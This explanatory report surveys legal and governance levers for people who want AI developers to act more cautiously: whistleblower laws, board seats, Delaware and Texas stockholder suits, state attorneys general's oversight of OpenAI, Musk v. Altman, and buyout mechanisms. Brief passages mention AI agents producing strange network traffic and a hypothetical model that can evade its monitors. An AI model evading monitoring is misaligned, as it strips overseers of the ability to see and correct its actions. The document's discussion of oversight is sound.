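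The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, with documents, from people who have a professional connection to a developer. Officials can ask the whistleblower questions through the tool without learning their name, and should normally give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but according to AIWI, the directive's protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, so the engineer would rely mainly on the EU keeping their identity secret. Protection may also vary within Europe, because artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement it.

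Going to the press is riskier because OpenAI classifies media leaks as misconduct. The policy's European appendix says that EU law may protect public disclosure if earlier reports brought no timely action, if the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 to protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has applied to federal workers for decades and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. The Act would probably cover the warning about the hospital network.

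The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses. This may not hurt the bill, since it has supporters in both parties.

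None of these laws lets a whistleblower block a release. They can protect the job of an employee who gives a warning, but the regulator who receives it needs separate legal authority to stop the company. They also help dissenters who want caution far more than those who want speed. An employee who thinks people are dying because a medical model has been delayed will struggle to describe the delay as a legal violation or a specific danger caused by the company.

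### Bargaining power

Employees have the most influence when the company cannot quickly replace them and they act together before a deadline. If 30 people know how to run a difficult stage of training and 20 of them refuse to do it, they may delay a model more than a petition from 1,000 people in other departments would. Those 20 would have much less influence after the model's release.

Large equity stakes weaken employees' willingness to use this power. Suppose an employee has $4 million in shares that she will lose if the company dismisses her, and she wants a delay that would reduce the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost her $80,000. But if campaigning for it raises her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, that risk adds an expected loss of $400,000, before counting her salary. She might be willing to lose $80,000 for a safer policy but still be afraid to campaign for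 it.

Automation weakens employees in another way. If people do all the research, a refusal by half of them could stop half the work, but if AI systems do 80% of it and the remaining staff can supervise them, the same refusal might stop only 10%. The few people who can check the systems' work could become harder to replace, so automation might concentrate bargaining power in their hands before removing it. Automation would also leave fewer people who see problems first-hand, and employees who cannot follow the work would have little specific to report.

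### Would employee directors help?

Some countries give employees a place on the board by law. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give employee representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Shareholders still have the final say, because they can normally choose the chair, who gets a second vote in a tie. German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees generally give staff a third of the seats.

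Economists have found that employee directors have smaller effects than either side of the debate might expect. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for employees to hold one-third of supervisory board seats in some new companies but kept it for existing ones. They found that employee representation had little effect on wages and did not reduce investment, and that companies with employee directors built up more capital. Research on Norway and Finland has also found modest effects. These studies are decent evidence that employee directors do not ruin companies, but they provide little evidence about whether employee directors prevent rare disasters.

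Volkswagen's history gives some reason to doubt that employee board seats would help catch safety problems. Employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known about the software, but having them on the board did not expose it in time. Employee directors also have to think about jobs, which a safety delay might threaten.

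A Delaware company could create a board seat for employees through its charter, without a new law. Anthropic, for example, could let its employees elect a director using the Class E shares they already hold. Like the trust's appointees, that director could not simply follow instructions.

One employee seat on the board could still change the result of a close vote. In the earlier example, the trust's four directors each had an 80% chance of supporting a stricter safety framework and the other three opposed it, so it passed 41% of the time. If an employee director with a 50% chance of supporting the framework replaced one of the three opponents, it would pass about 61% of the time. If the staff elected another firm opponent, the chance would stay at 41%.

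An employee director might help more by bringing information to the board. For example, an employee director at OpenAI could have asked about the agents' strange network traffic in May 2026 if one of the engineers who noticed it had thought to mention it.

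## Lawsuits and state attorneys general

An employee director could ask for the company's records as part of the job. A stockholder without a board seat may have to sue for them, and often needs them before any other lawsuit can succeed. Courts can order a company to act or make directors pay for harm they allowed, but judges rarely do either over an honest business decision.

### Getting the records

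Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets anyone who owns even one share inspect a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath and can sue in the Court of Chancery if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days.

Investigating possible wrongdoing counts as a proper purpose, but the stockholder needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This takes some evidence, though much less than proof that wrongdoing probably happened. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI stockholder could have cited the company's own account of the incident. Simply disagreeing with a release would not be enough.

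Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. A stockholder can now ordinarily get only formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received before they acted. To get other records, such as emails, the stockholder usually has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. The company can also insist on confidentiality.

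Much of the evidence about a dangerous model is likely to be in staff messages that never reach the board. Suppose a researcher emails the chief executive that a model can evade its monitors, and he tells nobody. A stockholder who read the board minutes would see that the directors had not discussed the monitors, but would not learn that the researcher had warned the chief executive.

### Suing over failed oversight

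A stockholder can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors illegally for referrals. The stockholder must prove bad faith, not just carelessness, by showing that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems or had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

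For years these claims nearly always failed. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received warnings about listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

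The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

The 2025 changes would probably have hurt the Boeing plaintiffs more than the stockholder in *Marchand*. He relied largely on board minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety, and stockholders can still get minutes. The Boeing plaintiffs also used internal emails, which are now much harder to get.

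Safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as it is to an ice cream maker, but a *Caremark* claim would still be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety committees, so a plaintiff could hardly argue that their directors made no attempt at oversight. A plaintiff could more easily show that directors ignored a specific warning. Even then, courts distinguish between tolerating illegal conduct and taking a business risk that turns out badly, and lawfully releasing a model with known dangers looks more like a business risk. California's SB 53 helps plaintiffs because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework may also be breaking the law.

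The plaintiff must usually ask the board to sue first, or show that asking would be futile. On a board of seven, showing futility means giving reasons to doubt the impartiality of at least four directors. The plaintiff must also have owned stock at the time of the wrongdoing and keep it throughout the case. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at its listing in November 2026 could not sue over its decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

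Money from a successful suit goes to the company, so small investors have little reason to bring one. If a company worth $1.5 trillion recovered as much as Boeing did, a stockholder with $2 million of shares would gain about $317. Lawyers bring these cases mainly because the court may award them part of the recovery. They therefore have more reason to sue after an accident, when losses are large, than to sue to prevent one.

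Delaware also made it easier in 2025 to defend deals in which a controlling stockholder has a conflict of interest. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested stockholders now protects most of these deals. This matters little for an ordinary model release, because founders gain from it in the same way as other stockholders. It would matter more if a founder's other company wanted early access to a dangerous model.

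### Enforcing the balance at a public benefit corporation

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or stock worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, assuming all its shares have the same value, the minimum is:

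| Company | Calculation | Minimum holding |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | 2% × $1.5 trillion | $30 billion |
| Listed | The lesser of $30 billion and $2 million | $2 million, or about 0.00013% of the company |

Listing therefore lowers the minimum by a factor of 15,000. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares. A hundred investors with $20,000 each could qualify together, but holding slightly more would be safer because the shares are valued on the day they sue. OpenAI is unlisted, so at a valuation of $852 billion the minimum is about $17 billion.

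Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold only to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. The threshold now covers every suit to enforce the balance, so stockholders cannot avoid it by suing in their own names.

Plaintiffs who reach court still have to overcome the safe harbour, which protects only informed and disinterested decisions. Their best chance is probably to attack how the board decided. If directors approved a powerful cyber model without asking who might be attacked with it, a judge could find them uninformed, though two pages of competent analysis in the board papers might defeat that argument.

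Plaintiffs can use the company's regular public benefit statement as evidence. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, and factual information about the results. Plaintiffs would have a better case against a board that promised to measure a model's misuse and never did.

Directors are unlikely to pay damages for an unbalanced decision. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, section 365(c) does not treat such a decision as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' liability, so the charter can protect them from having to pay. A court could instead block the decision or order the directors to make it properly, but they might then study the evidence and release the same model.

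An investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can bring the same kind of suit, arguing that the company gave profit too little weight when it chose to delay, but faces the same obstacles. That argument would be even weaker at OpenAI, whose directors are not allowed to consider profit when they decide on safety.

Directors owe no duty to employees or the public under the balancing rule, so an employee can sue under it only as a stockholder. At a listed company, a stockholder with $2 million of shares would qualify to sue alone. An outsider, such as a hospital that lost money in a cyberattack, could still sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to prove that claim and could not enforce the company's stated benefit.

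### Why attorneys general have a role at OpenAI

The public has a representative at OpenAI because a charity controls the company. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

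Both officials can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect its mission, but they cannot run OpenAI or choose its models. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the officials could intervene if the directors kept company board members who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The argument is plausible but untested, and a court would probably be reluctant to overrule directors who had made an honest judgement about a model.

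### The campaign against the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder that gave money to health care, education and science. In an April 2025 open letter, "Not For Private Gain", former OpenAI employees, law professors, AI researchers and others asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. Dozens of California nonprofits separately asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets.

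OpenAI announced a revised plan on 5 May that kept the nonprofit in control, and the campaigners sent further objections a week later. Their own comparison of the original proposal with the result gives a fair idea of what changed:

| Subject | Earlier structure | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security |
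| Nonprofit's control | Over management | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI must publish its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival gets close to artificial general intelligence first. But the campaigners do not consider the promise legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

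They also worry that the nonprofit has a right to more shares only if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This gives the nonprofit, whose committee can halt releases, a financial reason to favour speed. Another concern is that stockholders can dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against a dismissal, the others need about 90% of the remaining votes.

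It is hard to know how much of this was due to the campaigners. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, six months before their letter, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Her office says she and Bonta prompted OpenAI to change its plan. The campaigners probably strengthened the officials' position by making the legal case publicly, but they could not have blocked the restructuring themselves.

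### What the states can enforce

The attorneys general got more than promises about the committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the state ways to watch OpenAI and take it to court:

- The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. If the notice is incomplete, it does not count as filed.
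- Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations.
- The attorney general can hire experts to examine a change that requires 21 days' notice, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost.
- Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

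If OpenAI planned to weaken the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, the state would have three weeks to negotiate or ask a judge to block the change. OpenAI does not have to notify the state about releasing a model, so officials might learn of a dangerous one at a quarterly meeting, or from the news after its release.

The agreement also depends on officials being willing to enforce it. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor may have other priorities. California also has an economic interest in OpenAI, which, according to the agreement, brings thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. Former employees who think OpenAI has broken the agreement can send evidence to the attorney general, but the agreement gives them no right to enforce it themselves.

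### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission without waiting for an attorney general to act. He had helped found the nonprofit in 2015 and donated about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust, deceived him and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He later accused Microsoft of helping them.

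Musk first asked the court to block the restructuring while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial, Fortune (2025) reported. She called it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to enforce the trust. Until 1964, only the attorney general could do so in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. In 2005 an appeals court also let a donor sue when the University of California, Los Angeles, failed to meet the conditions of a gift for a medical professorship. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Musk, as a donor, had standing too. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary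 Judgment* gives her reasons. OpenAI also objected that Musk gave the money through other charities and funds, but she let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Her reasoning could help other donors who attached clear conditions to their gifts, but not employees who contributed only labour or investors who bought a stake in the for-profit company.

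The evidence included private notes by Brockman that were embarrassing for OpenAI. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, had wanted control of it and had attached no conditions to his donations. They also pointed out that he had started a rival, xAI, before he sued.

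The trial lasted three weeks. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

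On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision, and she agreed. The claims against Microsoft also failed.

In effect, the jury found that before August 2021, more than three years before he sued, Musk already knew about the conduct he complained of. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The judge, however, had found no evidence that Altman told Musk that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the business.

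Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict therefore shows that donors need to sue promptly, but not that OpenAI acted properly.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge saw substantial evidence for the verdict.

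Musk also could not immediately appeal in the ordinary way, because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Months later, she had not granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July, she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, with a jury trial set for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

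### SpaceX, xAI and Texas law

Musk's stockholders would find it harder to challenge him over safety. xAI was once a Nevada benefit corporation, with a duty to consider more than profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024. Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas company that no charity controls, so no attorney general can enforce a charitable mission there, the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware can at OpenAI.

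A Texas law of May 2025 lets a listed company require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before suing on its behalf. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be $45 billion of stock. In Delaware, one share is enough for an ordinary oversight suit. If SpaceX adopted the full 3%, only a few very large investors could sue its directors over xAI's safety, and they would probably not want to oppose Musk.

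The same law makes these suits harder to win. Stockholders of a listed Texas company must generally prove that its directors committed fraud or intentional misconduct, knowingly broke the law or went beyond the company's legal powers. A claim like the one in *Marchand*, that directors never set up a system to hear about safety problems, would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could show that the neglect was deliberate. Texas also excludes most emails and text messages from the records stockholders have a right to inspect.

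A company may be able to keep some disputes out of court by requiring arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC dropped its long-standing resistance to companies going public with clauses that force investors to arbitrate federal securities claims, such as a claim that the company lied about its safety tests. Delaware amended its law the same year so that investors can still bring such claims in at least one of its courts. Texas has no clear equivalent, so an investor in SpaceX needs to check its charter and bylaws for an arbitration clause. Arbitration is usually private, so evidence like Brockman's notes might never become public.

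## Leaving, selling and being bought out

People who cannot change a safety policy by voting, arguing or suing can still leave. Anyone can resign or try to sell, but other ways of leaving depend on a particular deal, a contract or a judge's decision.

| Form of exit | What triggers it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | The employee's own decision | Nobody, and the employee may lose unvested shares |
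| Sale of shares | A willing buyer, plus the company's consent at many private companies | The buyer |
| Appraisal | Certain mergers and similar deals | The company that results from the deal |
| Contractual buyout | Whatever event the contract names | Whoever the contract names |
| Court-ordered buyout | In Britain, unfair treatment of a shareholder; in Delaware, very little | Usually the other shareholders or the company |

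A resignation hurts the company only if the employee is hard to replace, and it can leave the remaining staff less cautious overall. Suppose ten researchers advise on releases, and six want more testing. If three of the six resign and the company does not replace them, a six-to-four majority for more testing becomes a four-to-three majority against it. Hirschman similarly argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics early.

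Selling shares has the same drawback, because the buyer gets the votes and probably worries less about safety than the seller. Public investors in Anthropic can sell on Nasdaq, but OpenAI's stockholders have to wait for a private sale that the company permits.

### Appraisal after a merger

An appraisal right lets a stockholder reject the price offered in a merger and ask a judge to set a fair one. *Section 262 of the Delaware General Corporation Law* grants this right for mergers, consolidations and some changes to a company's legal form or place of incorporation. Dropping a pledge to pause or releasing a dangerous model does not trigger it.

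Even when a deal qualifies, stockholders can easily lose the right to a court valuation by mistake. If the company holds a meeting on the deal, they must send a written demand before the vote, and voting against the deal does not count as a demand. They must also keep their shares until the deal takes effect, and someone must ask the court for a valuation within 120 days after it does. In valuing the shares, the judge leaves out any value that comes from the deal itself.

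Holders of listed shares usually have no appraisal right if they receive only listed shares in exchange. Anthropic's public stockholders could therefore seek appraisal if a buyer paid cash, but not if it paid entirely in its own Nasdaq-listed stock.

A company can extend appraisal to amendments of its charter. This could help dissenters if the charter required outside review of every model. In the earlier example, holders of 30% of a $100 billion company want that review and the other 70% do not. If the majority deleted the requirement, the dissenters could demand about $30 billion in cash. Few majorities would pay that to save the $2 billion cost of review. The same right would protect a minority that preferred loose rules if the majority tried to add the requirement.

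Delaware once let some stockholders demand fair value for their shares, a right called appraisal, if they opposed turning their company into a public benefit corporation. Legislators repealed that right in 2020.

### Delaware leaves buyouts to contracts

Minority stockholders in a private company may be unable to find a buyer for their shares. Delaware courts will not normally intervene to help them, as the state's Supreme Court made clear in *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993).

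The case concerned E.C. Barton & Co., an Arkansas lumber company. Its founder had left the voting shares to loyal employees and most of the non-voting shares to his family. The company helped employees turn their stock into cash through a staff share plan and life insurance on senior managers, but gave the family no comparable way to sell. It did offer several times to buy the family's shares, including in 1985 at $25 each, when the book value was $26.35.

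Fourteen holders of non-voting stock sued, and the trial court ordered the company to buy their shares at a price set by an independent appraiser. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the directors had to treat these stockholders fairly but not necessarily equally, and refused to order "a court-imposed stockholder buy-out for which the parties had not contracted". The judges reasoned that investors who want a way to sell their shares can bargain for one before they buy them.

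The court reaffirmed this approach in *Blaustein v. Lord Baltimore* (2014). Delaware Litigation's *No right of minority in Delaware to put shares to corporation* (2014) explains that directors of a closely held company have no general duty to buy out minority shareholders. The law firm Morris James notes that many other jurisdictions give them more protection.

An investor in an AI developer could negotiate a right to sell its shares back if the company abandons outside review. The best time to ask is before investing, when the company still needs the money. The contract also has to set a price, because the two sides will probably disagree about the company's value once they have fallen out.

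Even a well-written buyout contract may not get a shareholder paid. Delaware law limits a company's ability to buy back its own shares when its finances are weak. In 2010, an investor in the software consultancy ThoughtWorks could not force the company to redeem most of its stock, because the company lacked the funds to pay lawfully. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power could have the same problem.

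### Britain's unfair-prejudice petition

British law gives minority shareholders a remedy they do not have to negotiate. *Companies Act 2006, Section 994* (2006) lets a shareholder go to court if the company is being run in a way that is "unfairly prejudicial" to the interests of some or all shareholders, including the one who complains. If the judge agrees, *Companies Act 2006, Section 996* (2006) allows almost any suitable order. The judge can make the company or the other shareholders buy the petitioner's shares, tell the company to stop doing something, or regulate its future conduct.

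A British judge has a much wider choice of remedies than appraisal offers, and could in principle order a developer to restore an outside review that it had promised its shareholders. But the petitioner is more likely to be bought out. New Law Journal's *The Flexible Friend* (2017) describes a share purchase as the most common order.

Shareholders cannot demand a buyout merely because they disagree about policy or no longer trust one another. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (House of Lords, 1999), a majority owner discussed giving his manager an equal share of the business, then changed his mind. The manager lost because the owner had never firmly promised him the shares. Lord Hoffmann explained that unfairness usually means breaking the rules that shareholders agreed to, or using those rules in bad faith.

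A dissenter therefore needs to show that the others broke a promise. St John's Chambers' *Unfair Prejudice Petitions* (2023) explains that a petition can rest on a breach of a shareholders' agreement about how to run the company. If the founders of a British developer had signed an agreement to have outsiders review every model, one of them could petition if the others skipped a review. The founder could also petition before a planned release, but according to St John's Chambers' *Unfair prejudice petitions and derivative actions* (2018), a court would probably find the petition premature if it were based on "mere fears" about what the company might do.

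The majority can often end a case by offering to buy the petitioner out. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2011) describes Lord Hoffmann's view that excluding a shareholder from the business is not unfair if the other shareholders make a reasonable offer for the shares. A petitioner who wanted a safer policy could therefore be paid for the shares but have no further say in the company.

DLA Piper's *Supreme Court confirms no time bar for unfair prejudice claims* (2026) reports that Britain's highest court decided by four to one that no statutory time limit applies to shareholders' unfair prejudice petitions. But the remedy is of no use against Google DeepMind, because Google's parent owns all of its London company and there are no minority shareholders to bring a petition.

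### Naming a price

Partners who expect to fall out can agree to a shotgun clause. One side names a price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Because the side that names the price could end up either buying or selling at it, the clause should encourage a fair offer.

The clause works much less well when one side has more money. Suppose the 70% majority invokes it and names a price that values the $100 billion company at $60 billion. The dissenters can sell their 30% for $18 billion or buy the other 70% for $42 billion. If they can raise $42 billion, they get shares worth $70 billion, and the majority loses $28 billion. If they can't, they have to sell for $12 billion less than their shares are worth. A majority that knows they can't raise the money can therefore safely name a low price.

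A rich minority can use the same trick if the 70% belongs to employees with little cash. The minority names the same low price, and employees who cannot find $18 billion to buy its shares must sell their own for $42 billion, losing control of the company and $28 billion in value. A fair clause would give the poorer side several months to find outside investors, or have an independent valuer set a minimum price.

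Even partners with plenty of money have a reason not to name their true valuation. Suppose two partners each own half of a developer. The first values the whole company at $140 billion and thinks the second's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $50 billion to $150 billion. On average, she does best by naming $120 billion, halfway between her own valuation and the $100 billion midpoint of that range. If the second partner values the company at $130 billion, he buys her half at the valuation she named, even though she values the company more than he does.

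### When partners can part efficiently

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) works out when a better procedure can avoid this mistake. It calls a division efficient if the partner who values the business most ends up with all of it. The procedure must also let each partner expect to do at least as well as they would by keeping their share, and it can't use money from outsiders.

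Such a procedure exists only if nobody owns too much. For two partners with shares *r*₁ and *r*₂, each equally likely to have any valuation within the same range, the condition is:

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3

Each partner must therefore own between about 21% and 79%. A 70–30 split qualifies because 0.49 + 0.09 is 0.58, but an 80–20 split gives 0.68 and fails.

Partners with equal shares do not know whether they will end up buying or selling, so they gain little by lying about the company's value. Someone who owns 95% expects to be paid for a very large stake and has a strong reason to exaggerate it. With more partners, one of them can own a somewhat larger share, up to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

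In Cramton and colleagues' procedure, the smaller owners first compensate the larger ones. Everyone then submits a sealed bid. With two partners, the higher bidder takes the company and pays the other the difference between the bids. The partners know this rule, so they don't simply bid their valuations.

This protects partners on average, but not in every case. In the example of the equal partners with valuations of $140 billion and $130 billion, the second values his half at $65 billion and, before the bidding, expects to end up about $8.7 billion better off than if he kept it. But when the first partner narrowly outbids him, he gets only $13.5 billion, a risk many investors would refuse to accept.

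Some of the theorem's assumptions also fit an AI developer badly. Cramton and colleagues assume that everyone can afford any payment, cares only about expected gains and has a valuation independent of the others'. At a frontier developer, both sides' valuations depend on the same unknown future revenue, so one partner's bid could change the other's estimate. The 21% to 79% range applies only when all possible valuations are equally likely.

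A more serious problem for safety is that an efficient division takes account only of the partners. A partner who thinks only about sales may well value the company more highly than one who worries about cyberattacks on hospitals, and the procedure would then give the less careful partner full control.

### Three deals for the 30%

The dissenters in the example want a delay that would cost the company $2 billion. They and the majority could end their disagreement in three ways.

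| Deal | Money needed | Resulting policy | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority buys out the minority | $30 billion | No delay | Unchanged |
| Minority buys just over 20% more of the votes | At least $20 billion | Delay, if the new directors agree | Lower, if review works |
| Minority compensates the others for the delay | $1.4 billion | Delay, by agreement | Lower, if review works |

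The first deal pays the dissenters the full value of their shares, but the company still releases the same models on the same dates, so a model that could help criminals attack a hospital remains just as dangerous. The risk might even grow, because nobody with a large stake would be left to object. The majority also has little reason to offer this deal in Delaware, since it can already outvote the dissenters without paying them.

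With just over half the votes, the dissenters could replace the directors. They could later resell the shares they bought with the $20 billion, so if they bought at the current price, they would lose only $1 billion, their half of the delay's $2 billion cost. But stockholders usually demand a premium for control. At 25% above the current price, the extra shares would cost $25 billion, and the dissenters would lose $6 billion in total, made up of the $5 billion premium and their $1 billion share of the delay's cost.

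The third deal needs the least cash. The dissenters would pay the other stockholders $1.4 billion and bear $600 million of the delay's cost on their own shares, so the policy would cost them $2 billion in all. Compensation would be cheaper than buying control if control carried a premium of more than 5%.

But compensation has its own problems. The majority knows more about the company's sales and could claim that a $2 billion delay would cost $4 billion. It could even plan a reckless release, hoping someone would pay to stop it. Directors who took money for themselves in return for a decision would also breach their duty of loyalty, so it would be safer for the dissenters to pay the company under a contract that disinterested directors approve.

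Dissenters who want looser rules could also use the third deal. If loosening an existing safeguard would cost the company $2 billion, the dissenters could pay the other stockholders $1.4 billion to accept the change. Nobody would compensate the people outside the company who faced more danger as a result.

### Hold-outs and funding

One unwilling stockholder can sometimes block a deal that everyone else accepts. If the dissenters needed every other stockholder's consent to a delay, the last few to agree could demand far more than their share of the $1.4 billion. An agreement with the company avoids this problem, because the directors can accept it on behalf of all the stockholders.

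Dissenters who wanted to buy enough votes to delay releases would find it easier to persuade small stockholders to sell than dissenters who planned to speed up releases and raise profits. Small stockholders often refuse to sell when they expect a new owner to make the company more valuable. But they would expect a delay to reduce the company's value to $98 billion, so if they thought the dissenters who wanted one would win control, they would rather sell at today's price than keep their shares.

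The directors can also block a takeover with a poison pill, which is a threat to sell discounted new shares to every stockholder except a buyer whose stake exceeds a set percentage. The majority can buy out dissenters who refuse to sell by approving a merger that turns their shares into cash. Courts look closely at such a merger when a controlling stockholder arranges it, and the dissenters would have an appraisal right, but they could still lose their votes against their will.

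Funding is the other difficulty. The company could pay for the $30 billion buyout by borrowing or by spending money it would otherwise use for research. Dissenters who borrowed $20 billion at 8% would owe $1.6 billion a year in interest, and their lenders would probably object to a policy that reduced profits. A wealthy donor could more easily fund the $1.4 billion, though few charities could pay that much for every policy they wanted to change.

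At the same percentages and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, buying out the dissenters would cost about $256 billion, while compensating everyone else for a delay would cost $12 billion. The dissenters could not gain control of OpenAI by buying a majority of its shares, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Nor could they gain control of Anthropic this way, because its founders hold 50.1% of general votes however many shares other people buy.

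### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his co-founders made the most consequential exit so far when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research, and TIME reported that he wrote most of the company's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive.

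Their departure did not slow OpenAI or make it more cautious at the time. The company kept raising money from Microsoft and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had also lost some of the people most likely to argue for caution.

The exit may later have changed OpenAI's policy through competition. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. But the British government had also asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

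Leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic also gave later dissenters somewhere to go, but it added another company to the race, and in 2026 Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. It is hard to judge whether the world is safer as a result. Employees who thought OpenAI too cautious could also leave to start a less careful company, and they might find investors even more easily.

### The resignations of 2024

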